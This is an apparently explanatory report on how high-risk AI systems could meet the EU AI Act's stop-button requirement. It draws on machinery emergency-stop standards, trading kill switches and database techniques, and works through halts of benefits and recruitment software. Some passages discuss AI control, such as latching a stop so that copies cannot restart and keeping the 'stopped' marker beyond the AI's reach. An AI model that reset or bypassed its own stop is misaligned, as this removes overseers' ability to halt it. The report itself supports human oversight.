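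However, the TS 8200 definition is flawed because it sets no threshold for unwanted consequences. Nearly every stop has some, if only lost time, and TS 8200 itself has a clause on the cost of control. If the definition were read literally, hardly any state would count as safe. A sensible provider would take the range of consequences from TS 8200 and the idea of tolerable risk from IEC 61508.

Under TS 8200, every state that is not safe is unsafe, including uncertain states. If an overseer presses the stop and the screen freezes, the system counts as unsafe until someone establishes what it is doing. One kind of unsafe state is the out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communication has failed. De-energise-to-trip design is valuable here because the system stops when the connection is lost.

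ISO/IEC also sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. A stop button that doesn't show whether it worked meets only the second condition. The specification recommends that designers make each state observable by qualified people, define how the system enters it, and make it last long enough to test. A provider following this advice would treat "halted" as a state with its own entry command and tests, rather than as whatever condition the system is in when the program ends.

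TR 5469 focuses more on how to build the safety functions. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety functions, from level A, where the AI is part of a safety-relevant system, to level D, where it has no effect on the safety function because the designers have separated the two. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods was known for Class III when the report came out in January 2024.

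Together, the two scales strongly support keeping the AI out of the stop function. For Class III technology, the report offers no solution at levels A to C, but at level D engineers can apply established safety concepts whatever the class of AI. This separation therefore lets a provider use well-tested methods even if nobody understands how the model reaches its outputs. The provider loses that advantage if the stop relies on the model to recognise the command and wind itself down.

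TR 5469 describes three architectures, which designers can combine. A backup without AI can take over, either as an alternative controller or by taking a simple action such as power-off. A supervisor function can keep the AI within safe limits. Several models can vote on the output.

For moving systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text requires the supervisor function to decide to intervene while the system can still reach a safe state, allowing for its inertia. Consider a vehicle that brakes at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. From a speed *v* it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20. A supervisor that only caps the speed at 20 metres per second would allow the vehicle to travel at that speed with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, when braking can no longer prevent a collision. A much lower cap would prevent this but lose most of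 the benefit of the AI. The supervisor therefore has to check the distance and the speed together, and brake before the distance falls to *v*²/2*a*.

The supervisor can also be a person, but the report warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an autonomous car drives very carefully because of black ice. The human driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is driving so carefully, and takes control.

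Some of these texts will probably change before the stop rule applies. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, ISO/IEC is replacing TR 5469, which sets no requirements, with a technical specification, TS 22440, whose first part contains requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Comments on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. TS 8200 is still in its first edition, from April 2024.

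The older standards IEC 61508 (last published in 2010) and ISO 26262 (2018) are also being revised. The IEC has clarified some of the definitions in IEC 61508 for its third edition. Voting on the part that contains them closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. In December 2024 ISO published a separate document on machine learning in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), and in October 2026 it registered a project for the vocabulary of a fuller series. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

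## What can be borrowed from emergency stops on machines?

The "'stop' button" in Article 14 has an obvious precedent in the red emergency stop button on factory machines. Engineers have specified how the factory button should behave in far more detail than anyone has for AI. Much of that detail would suit any automated system, but the rest depends on facts about machines, for example that a bystander can usually see the danger.

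### What an emergency stop has to do

The main design standard is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850. It defines an emergency stop as a function that is started by a single human action and is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people or damage to the machine or the work in progress. This definition suits the stop rule because it covers emergencies that arise in normal operation, for instance when someone has stepped into the wrong place, as well as those caused by a fault.

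The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. However, it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may have to keep working after the stop to protect people.

Once someone has pressed the button, no start command has any effect on the stopped parts until a person deliberately resets the stop. Engineers call this latching. Suppose a conveyor catches a worker's sleeve and a colleague presses the button. Without latching, a third person at another panel could restart the belt while the two were still freeing the sleeve. Resetting the stop must only allow someone to start the machine, not start it. A restart therefore takes two separate decisions, and the instructions must tell users to inspect the machine before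 resetting the stop.

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of guards or other safety functions. *Standards and options for e-stops*, in the trade magazine Control Design, explains that the button does not keep people away from the hazard.

The standard also requires a design that lets people press the emergency stop without first weighing the effects. The designer must therefore consider those effects in advance and ensure that hazardous movements stop "in an appropriate manner", without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. This may require a particular rate of braking or a fixed shutdown sequence. Some machines must do more than stop, for example by reversing a pair of rollers to release a hand. This requirement is the closest in the machinery standards to the Act's "halt in a safe state".

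ISO 13850 does not apply to hand-held machines or to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The second exemption resembles an exception to the stop rule that Parliament proposed but that is not in the final Act.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by how the machine comes to rest, regardless of who or what triggers the stop. The examples come from Control Design.

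| Stop category | What happens | Example | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Pulling the plug and waiting for the machine to run down | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A motor drive slows the motor along a set ramp, then cuts out | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | An ordinary production stop | No |

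The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment. Cutting the power at once can be less safe, because a heavy flywheel would then coast for a long time, whereas category 1 uses the motor to brake it first. A manual for one of ABB's robot controllers, ManualsLib's *Product manual*, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors bring the arm to rest and the controller cuts their power after about one second. (Some robots also drop their load or collapse without power, which a later section covers.) Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the machine still has power afterwards and could move again without any further step.

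An emergency stop button must be red on a yellow background, easy to hit and self-latching, and a button drawn on a touchscreen does not qualify. The current standard for the devices themselves, from the IEC (2026), excludes any without a mechanical latch. One expert consulted by Control Design insists on a physical switch, and another describes a stop carried out by software, in which the motor drive cuts the current that produces torque but stays switched on. These answers are compatible, because the first concerns the button and the second concerns what happens after someone presses it. A menu command may count as a "similar procedure" under the AI Act, but it would not qualify as an emergency stop device on a machine.

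### How stopping time sets the distance

The previous section compared the time a stop takes with the time until a fault becomes a hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, turns a similar comparison into a distance on the factory floor. It covers safeguards that react when a person approaches, such as light curtains and scanners, and gives the distance they need from the danger so that the machine stops before the person arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the current formula:

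**S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z**

- S is the separation distance, measured from the point where the safeguard triggers to the hazard zone.
- K is the speed of approach, which is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand or arm.
- T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor triggers until the risk has fallen as intended. It includes the control system's reaction, the machine's own stopping time and a tolerance. A manufacturer that measures T takes the highest of ten results.
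- D<sub>DS</sub> is the distance a body part can reach over, through or under the safeguard before triggering it.
- Z covers further allowances, for example for measurement errors or weakening brakes.

Germany's statutory accident insurers work through an example in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). A sensor above an industrial robot watches a cylinder of space around it, and the robot stops 0.3 seconds after the sensor detects someone. The sensor reliably detects objects at least 55 millimetres thick. A forearm with an outstretched hand can get past it unnoticed, which adds 388 millimetres. The sensor may also miss a body part until it is fully inside the cylinder, which adds another 55 millimetres, and errors in locating the person add 50. The result is:

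S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 388 + (55 + 50) = 480 + 388 + 105 = 973 mm

People may therefore work freely up to just under a metre from the robot's reach. A coarser sensor that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more could let a whole arm through, so the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres. The first row of the table gives DGUV's results, and the other two show results from the same formula for slower robots.

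| Response time T | Sensor detects 55 mm | Sensor detects 70 mm | Sensor detects 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 973 mm | 1,450 mm | 1,580 mm |
| 0.6 s | 1,453 mm | 1,930 mm | 2,060 mm |
| 1.0 s | 2,093 mm | 2,570 mm | 2,700 mm |

Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 millimetres to the required distance. The same calculation gives the longest stopping time a space allows. A factory with only 1.2 metres to spare and the finest of these sensors needs a robot that stops within (1,200 − 493) / 1,600 = 0.44 seconds. If worn brakes later increase that to 0.5 seconds, the required distance grows to 1,293 millimetres, and the line marked on the floor is then too close to the robot.

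The hazard itself may also move. For a person approaching from an unknown direction, the current edition adds the distance the machine travels before it stops. As an illustration, an autonomous cart that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.6 seconds and 350 millimetres to stop. A person walking towards it covers 960 millimetres in that time, so the two need 1,310 millimetres between them, before any allowance for reach or error. Doubling the cart's speed to 2 metres per second more than doubles that distance, to 2,960 millimetres.

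These distances apply only to people aged 14 or over who are walking or reaching, since ISO excludes running, jumping and falling. The standard does not cover how to calculate the position of emergency stop buttons, and its formula has no term for the time a person needs to notice a danger and react. It does cover reset buttons, which designers must now place at a calculated distance so that nobody can reset the machine while standing inside the cell. Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze, interviewed in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), says the old rule only told designers to keep the reset out of reach of the danger zone.

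Where there isn't enough room for the distance, designers can delay access instead. The European Commission's guide to the current Machinery Directive explains that if an operator could reach the moving parts before they stop, the guard needs a lock that keeps it closed until the danger has passed.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive from 20 January 2027. Annex III of its consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes much of the engineering tradition legally binding. Machinery must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping takes priority over starting. Once the machine has stopped, the power to its moving parts must go off. If production requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor and maintain the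 stopped condition.

Machinery also needs one or more emergency stop devices, with exemptions like those in ISO 13850. These devices must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and they are a back-up to other safeguards. Operators must be able to identify, see and reach them easily because "a split-second reaction may be crucial", as the European Commission notes of the same requirement in the directive. Where machines work together, the emergency stop must also halt connected equipment if leaving it running could be dangerous.

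The most interesting part for AI is a new section on autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse robots. CEN, the European standards body, lists the section's definitions of "supervisor" and "supervisory function" among the additions to the old annex. The supervisor is a person who oversees the machine remotely, without watching it all the time. The machine must send the supervisor complete and accurate information about what it is doing, and alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. An external emergency stop switch can provide part of the supervisory function for mobile robots, according to Computer&Automation's *Forced to act*.

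The supervisory function may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Taken literally, this would prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine after a camera failure, even though that failure is a good reason to stop it. The section's last requirement mostly solves this problem, because the machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

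### The 2026 amendment

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the provisions, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery in that section. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Before the move, its manufacturer might have faced one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine.

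In exchange, the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" and that the level of protection is consistent with the AI Act. This duty is stricter than the one for aircraft, which is to take the requirements into account. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, and either Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within two months, which either can extend to four.

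The word "relevant" still leaves the Commission some choice, and it might conclude that the existing emergency stop already reflects Article 14(4)(e). That conclusion would be reasonable for a robot arm in a cell, since pressing the button ends whatever the AI was doing with the arm. It would be less convincing for machines that need no emergency stop because it would not reduce the risk. An overseer may still have reason to interrupt the AI in such a machine or switch the machine to simpler control.

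When EUROGIP described the change on 6 August 2026, the delegated act was still to come, and EUROGIP warned that the result would depend on the act's precise content. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act for a presumption of conformity, but these offer little help with stopping until the standard on human oversight appears. Between January 2027 and the delegated act, a robot maker must fit an emergency stop as before but will not yet have to meet the AI-specific requirements.

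### A robot's stop function for any AI

One attempt to apply the machine tradition to AI in general predates the Act. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published a catalogue for developers and auditors at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. (The German original appeared in 2021.) If an application has a high need for protection in safety and security, the catalogue requires a designated stop function with five features:

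- It has priority over all other functions.
- It shuts down all threats from the parts that the application controls.
- It provides a way to control threats arising from the application.
- It stays active until someone resets it.
- Only an explicit confirmation can reset it.

The catalogue bases this list on ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, and changes little beyond replacing the robot with "the application". Unlike ISO 13850, it does not require that a single human action be enough to start the stop, or forbid the reset from immediately restarting the system. It also does not mention stop categories or cutting power. Developers have to document the stop function, but they test it only as part of a general real-world trial before operation begins.

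Any guidance on Article 14 should include two of the catalogue's additions. First, a developer that lets only certain people use the stop must justify the restriction in terms of the risks. In a factory, anyone nearby can press the button by default, and a false alarm means some lost production. Letting any website visitor stop online software would invite sabotage, so the restriction will often be easy to justify there. Second, the catalogue warns that a sudden shutdown can carry its own risks, because a threat may persist while the system does nothing, and requires developers to document that they have instructed users about the consequences.

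### What carries over to AI

**Priority** applies to AI with almost no change, so the stop command should not wait in the same queue as the AI's other tasks. ISO's limit on priority is just as useful. For example, stopping a system that approves payments should not also switch off the fraud checks or the log.

Latching may matter even more for software than for machines. A halted press stays halted unless someone starts it, but many computing platforms automatically restart a program that has ended, and a timer may launch it again the next morning. An overseer who kills such a program might stop it for only a few seconds. The provider therefore needs a "stopped" marker, stored outside the program, that every copy must check before it starts and while it runs.

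The same goes for the **deliberate reset** and its separation from the restart. The provider can also borrow the rule that nobody inside the robot cell should be able to reach the reset button. An AI system with administrator rights over the computer that stores its "stopped" marker is like a person inside the cell who can reach that button. The marker should be stored where the AI can read it but cannot change it.

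The stop categories have rough equivalents in software. Killing a program at once resembles category 0 and may leave a record half written. Letting it finish or undo the current step and then withdrawing its access resembles category 1. Pausing a program that keeps its passwords and open connections resembles category 2, and the IEC's reason for ruling that out in an emergency applies here too, since one stray command could restart the program. A pause button is useful for intervening, but a provider should not offer it as the only stop.

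The principle that nobody should have to think before pressing the button is harder to borrow. A recruiter who halts a ranking system may delay hundreds of applications and have to explain this to a manager. ISO says the designer should make the consequences of stopping acceptable in advance, and a provider can do some of this by making the halted state less disruptive. Even so, the recruiter will probably hesitate longer than a worker who sees a colleague's hand near a blade.

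### Where the comparison fails

Machine builders can usually rely on people noticing a hazard. Under ISO 13850, designers decide what each emergency stop button controls partly by the area people can see from it and partly by whether they can recognise danger by sight, noise or smell. A biased ranking of applications gives no such sign, because each rejected application looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Without tools that reveal such patterns, the overseer would not know when to press the button. The supervisory function for mobile machinery is a better model than the emergency stop, because it requires the machine to alert its supervisor when something is wrong and to stay still when nobody can supervise it.

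Emergency stops also assume that the danger is in **one location**, near the button. ISO wants people to know what a button stops from its position or a simple pictogram, without reading a text or knowing beforehand. AI software may run as many copies in distant data centres and serve several customers at once. A button labelled "stop" could halt one recruitment round, everything one employer does with the software, or the service for all employers. The provider has to define each of these scopes and show the overseer which one the button controls. (For agents that act through several services, even finding everything that must stop is difficult, as a later section explains.)

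The third assumption is that **cutting the power ends the danger**. This is generally true of machines, with exceptions such as a flywheel that keeps spinning. But an AI system's outputs can still cause harm after the system is switched off. If a bank switches off its credit-scoring software, it prevents new scores, but the existing ones remain in other databases, where staff and other programs may keep using them. A stop for such software has to work at the point where outputs take effect, and someone has to deal with the outputs already released.

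The reasoning behind ISO 13855 still applies if time replaces distance. Suppose recruitment software sends out 40 rejections an hour. A fault takes five hours to show up in the monitoring, and the overseer needs another hour to check it and stop the system. By then, 240 people have received a faulty rejection. If the software instead holds every rejection for eight hours before sending it, the overseer can stop the system two hours before the first faulty rejection would go out. The delay serves the same purpose as the locked guard, but rejected applicants wait longer for an answer.

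The provider has no value for the human part of T. A machine builder can look up ISO's approach speeds, which ISO describes as time-tested and proven in practice. No comparable table shows how long a recruiter takes to notice that a ranking has gone wrong, so the provider would have to measure this with real overseers before it could choose the eight hours.

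## What is a safe halt for software that makes decisions about people?

Most systems on the Annex III list rank, score or recommend, and they have no moving parts to stop. A recruiter can close a ranking program without causing a physical accident, such as a dropped load or a lost air supply. The difficulty is what to do with the unfinished cases, because each one belongs to a person waiting for a job, a loan or a payment.

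### What a halt leaves half done

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to assess claims (an Annex III use), and an official stops it in the middle of the morning. The claims may be in any of four conditions, and some are in more than one:

- Some claims are still in the queue or part of the way through an assessment.
- Others have a recommendation that nobody has acted on. A caseworker may approve it that afternoon without knowing that a colleague has stopped the system.
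- For others, the office has already sent the claimant a decision. The claimant may have acted on it, for example by giving up a flat.
- Some results have gone into records that other departments use, such as a fraud warning copied to the tax office.

Ending the program deals only with the first group, and not very well. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls the results left behind in records "data debris" and suggests testing for it by checking whether current records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced.

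### The kill switch in financial trading

EU law already requires a software stop in one industry, algorithmic trading. The AI Act's stop rule does not cover algorithmic trading because it is not an Annex III use, but trading regulators had to deal with transactions left unfinished by a stop years before the Act.

The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, an obsolete function on that server began splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them out. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after each customer's order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million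 trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the obsolete function there too. Knight would almost certainly have lost less money if it had disconnected the program before looking for the fault.

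After the stop, Knight had about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions, meaning shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets rules for trading firms, treats orders and positions separately. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. This does not cover completed trades, for which Article 14 requires arrangements for managing outstanding positions. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. In the AI Act, the term "safe state" has to cover both cancelling pending actions and managing the effects of completed ones.

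Several details of the trading rules would suit Annex III software. A trading firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The firm does not need a single button for all its systems, but ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities markets authority, requires that a single decision be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A trading system must also disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay disabled until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This protects directly against the kind of repetition that cost Knight so much.

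*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to cancel them itself. An employer whose recruitment software stops responding might want the same from the company that hosts it.

The comparison is weaker for correcting harm already done. A trading firm can sell unwanted shares, and it has a strong reason to act quickly because it bears most of the loss. When recruitment software wrongly rejects people, the applicants bear the loss, and the employer may never notice. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) reviewed 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. When an organisation abandoned one already in use, it usually did not reconsider the decisions the algorithm had helped to make. The researchers knew of no employer that had gone back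 to the CVs it had rejected. They worked from public sources and could have missed quiet corrections, but the pattern suggests that a provider should not rely on the deployer to revisit past decisions without being asked.

### Tools for a clean halt

Database engineers have dealt with interrupted processes for decades, and providers can borrow most of what they need.

An **atomic transaction** groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Suppose refusing a claim involves saving the decision, closing the file and ordering a letter. A stop after the second step would leave the claimant with a closed file and no letter. With an atomic transaction, the database undoes the first two steps, and the claim goes back to the queue. It usually can't undo actions outside the database, such as an email that has already been sent.

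A **checkpoint** is a saved record of how far a process has got. Staff can use it to see which claims the program finished and where to resume. For decisions about people, it should also include which version of the model produced each result.

An operation is **idempotent** if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a claim as "refused" is idempotent, but paying €400 is not. The engineering blog post *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a trip-booking service that fails partway through a booking, so a customer who tries again might book everything twice. A benefits program can avoid paying twice after a restart by giving each payment a unique number and rejecting duplicates.

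**Draining a queue** means accepting no new cases while finishing those in progress. Engineers often take software out of service this way for maintenance. It is the wrong method when an overseer stops the system because its decisions look biased, since each case it finishes may produce another biased decision. In that situation, the stop should discard unfinished assessments and return those cases to the queue. A provider could offer both methods, as long as the emergency stop discards unfinished assessments.

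None of these tools helps once a letter has reached its recipient. For such steps, engineers write **compensating transactions**, which are new steps that make up for completed ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes breaking a long process into a series of smaller transactions. The database then guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

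Compensation seldom restores the earlier state. Knight could sell its unwanted shares only at a loss, and a letter withdrawing a refusal does not undo the weeks a claimant spent without money. Providers therefore have good reason to place irreversible steps as late in the process as possible. They should also write the compensating step for each one before release, because staff are unlikely to design it well during an incident.

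### What "safe" means when the risk is to rights

People can suffer from a missing decision as well as from a bad one, so switching off decision software does not by itself make it safe, even though it can't discriminate while it is off. Recital 58 of the Act, which explains why benefits systems are high-risk, mentions the rights to social protection and to an effective remedy. A claimant whose file sits in a stopped queue may get neither, because they receive no money and have no decision to appeal.

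In engineering, a state is safe if its risk is acceptable and stays acceptable without further action by the AI. This test can be adapted to software that makes decisions about people. The halted system's outputs should have no further effect until a person has reviewed them. Each pending case needs a person responsible for deciding it by a set date. Without a date, the risk grows each day. The provider should therefore state how long the halted state remains acceptable, which could be weeks for a university application but only days for emergency aid.

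It is harder to say whether a safe state also includes correcting past decisions. Article 14(4)(e) concerns how the system halts, and a refusal sent last month is no longer part of its operation. The provider also could not reopen that refusal, because the decision belongs to the public authority or employer. A duty to correct it would have to come from other law, such as discrimination law.

The provider does control whether anyone can find the affected people. If the stop erases the record of whom the system scored and on what basis, nobody can correct the errors and the harm continues. The safe state should therefore preserve that record, even on a narrow reading of the rule. An early step in Frimpong's proposed protocol for withdrawing AI systems is to "freeze the decision footprint", which means archiving the outputs, decision logs, alerts and data, along with a timeline from each decision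 to the action that followed. AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the human decided, which would show where staff had already departed from a faulty recommendation.

Frimpong concedes that organisations have little reason to volunteer evidence of their own failures. He expects them to adopt such a protocol only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly. The Act's separate logging requirement compels them to keep some of this evidence, but a log of the system's own events may not record what a caseworker later did with its output.

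### Where pending cases should rest

A stop can freeze pending cases, pass them to staff, or apply a default decision. Each option harms someone, as a hypothetical benefits office illustrates.

The office receives 100 new claims a day, 80 of them from eligible households. Its AI system stops for 15 working days, during which 1,500 claims arrive, 1,200 of them eligible. Without the system, staff can decide 60 claims a day. When the system stopped, its proposed cuts to some existing benefits were awaiting approval.

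| Resting state | New claims after 15 working days | Proposed cuts to existing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1,200 eligible households have no money | Payments continue at the old rate |
| Passed to people | About 480 eligible households are still waiting | Staff approve or reject each cut |
| Refused or cut by default | 1,200 eligible households have a wrong refusal | Every cut takes effect, including the wrong ones |
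| Paid by default | 1,200 eligible households have money, and so do 300 ineligible ones | Payments continue at the old rate |

Freezing keeps people in the situation they were in when the software was stopped. This protects existing recipients but harms new claimants, so one stop button may need to treat the two groups differently. *The Fall of an Algorithm* records that in Idaho, where an algorithm had cut people's home care budgets, a legal settlement guaranteed that they would keep their original budgets.

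Passing claims to people requires staff the office may no longer have. Public officials in the same review rushed to train human assessors after courts ruled their algorithms illegal. Even with trained staff, 600 of the 1,500 claims in the example are still undecided after three weeks. Taking them strictly in order of arrival would harm the people least able to wait, so staff need a way to identify urgent claims without relying on the halted system's scores.

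Refusal by default is the worst of these options for claimants because it leaves them as short of money as a freeze does and they also have to appeal. Paying every new claimant a provisional €400 would send €120,000 to ineligible households, and the office could decide in advance whether to accept that loss. Reclaiming the money later can do serious damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Frimpong describes, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. A provisional payment is safe for the recipient only if the office says at the outset when it will ask for the money back.

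AESIA gives the example of a program that proposes benefit amounts for an official to approve, and describes it as not requiring immediacy. That is reasonable if approval takes a day or two, but it would be a poor basis for planning a stop, which might leave a family waiting for weeks. The agency's separate advice to have a continuity plan therefore matters more here than its description suggests.

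The best arrangement for the invented office is probably a mixture in which staff would decide urgent claims first, claimants who had waited more than a few days would receive a provisional payment, and proposed cuts would stay frozen. The provider cannot choose this alone, because the office decides how to spend public money. But it can build a stop that treats the groups differently and ask the office to settle the details before the system goes live.

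### A recruitment tool stopped halfway

Recruitment differs from benefits because applicants compete, so a job offered to one is lost to the others. A benefits office that pays one household can usually still pay the next.

Published cases give little help with the details. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", but Frimpong found no verified account of how this affected the company's hiring afterwards. The most specific guidance is in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment software built on language models. Three of the questions concern the stop rule. They cover how the interruption procedure works, what information overseers have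 when they decide to use it, and, most usefully, how "previously processed instances" are handled when a malfunction halts the system.

Punzi and colleagues leave the answers to the provider. Their model system reads CVs, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores them and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter then makes the final decision. Suppose a bolder version also rejects low scorers automatically. An employer runs it on 1,000 applications, and at 11:00 a recruiter notices that people with career breaks are doing badly and presses the stop. The applications are then in these positions:

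| Position at 11:00 | Number | What the stop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 390 | Hold for a person to read |
| Partly processed | 10 | Discard the partial result and return to the queue |
| Scored and kept for the shortlist | 360 | Hide the scores and hold |
| Rejected, email not yet sent | 60 | Cancel the email and reopen the application |
| Rejected, email sent | 180 | Reopen the application and prepare a correction |

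If the stop ends only the scoring program, a separate mail program may still send the 60 waiting emails at noon, so the stop has to block the outbox too. If the tool has copied rejections to a sister company's database, the stop should also flag those records as unreliable, and someone has to check that the flag arrived.

The next step is to work out how many of the 600 scored applications need another look. Of these, 150 came from people with a career break, and the tool rejected 90 of them, or 60 per cent. It rejected 150 of the other 450, or about 33 per cent. If the tool had rejected both groups at the lower rate, it would have rejected 50 people with career breaks instead of 90. If the groups were otherwise similar, the fault probably caused about 40 rejections, but the figures do not show which 40.

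Rereading only the 240 rejected applications, at four minutes each, would take 16 hours. But the 60 people with career breaks who passed would keep scores that are probably too low, and they would lose out when the employer drew up the shortlist. Reading all 1,000 applications would take about 67 hours, or just under four working days for three recruiters who each spend six hours a day on it. This is fairer because everyone then competes on the same basis. UK exam boards did something similar after protests over grades assigned by an algorithm, when they replaced all of those grades with teachers' assessments.

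The employer should not interview anyone from the 360 until the review is finished. Otherwise the posts may be filled before a recruiter reaches the other 640, and reopening their applications would achieve nothing. The stop therefore has to hold the vacancy as well as the applications. A provider can arrange this only if its software also controls the later stages of hiring. If it doesn't, the provider should tell the employer in the instructions for use to pause those stages.

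Punzi and colleagues also ask how the provider would log a decision to suspend the system, and suggest recording the time between the first warning and the suspension. Suppose the monitoring software had first flagged the pattern at 9:30, and the tool sent 70 of the 180 emails between then and the suspension at 11:00. The log would show how many emails went out during the delay, which would help the employer decide whether the next warning should pause outgoing emails automatically. It would also be evidence of how promptly the employer acted under Article 26(5), which requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk.

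The question about processed cases is too narrow because it covers only halts due to malfunction. The 240 rejected applicants need the same treatment if the tool was working as designed but had learned a bias from past hiring.

The employer might prefer to wait for a repaired tool instead of reading 1,000 applications by hand, but it would then have to run all of them through the tool again. Punzi and colleagues warn that scores can become inconsistent when an outside supplier updates the underlying language model, so even the old scores for the 450 applications without a career break may not be comparable with new scores for the 400 that the tool had yet to score. In this case, a checkpoint that preserves the old scores is useful as evidence, but the tool should not resume from it.

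## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A stopped recruitment tool harms people slowly, by making them wait, but other systems can injure people within seconds of stopping. A stop may release energy that the system was holding back, leave the system in a dangerous place, cut the power it needs to stay balanced, or end a service that people depend on. Most of the documented accidents involved no AI, but stopping an AI system that controls the same equipment carries the same hazard.

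### Stored energy

Operators cannot simply switch off a chemical plant, Perez explains, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. In an illustrative case, a reaction in a tank gives off 500 kilowatts while a pump circulates cooling water. Cutting all power stops the pump but not the reaction. If the tank holds 10 tonnes of liquid, and each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C, the temperature rises by 1.5 °C a minute. A warmer reaction usually runs faster, so the rise accelerates. The operators therefore have to shut off the feed first and keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down. They can release the pressure and stop the pumps only after that.

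US law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and a court that halts work because of imminent danger must still let it end "in a safe and orderly manner". After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. The overseer of an AI system may be more like the employee than the operator, so a stop button for such a plant should start the whole shutdown sequence without requiring the person pressing it to know the steps.

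A train parked on a slope also has stored energy, and it can roll if its brakes fail. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The instructions treated the engine as safe to switch off, but the train needed it to stay stopped. The air pressure leaked away, and the train, which had stood still for hours, rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

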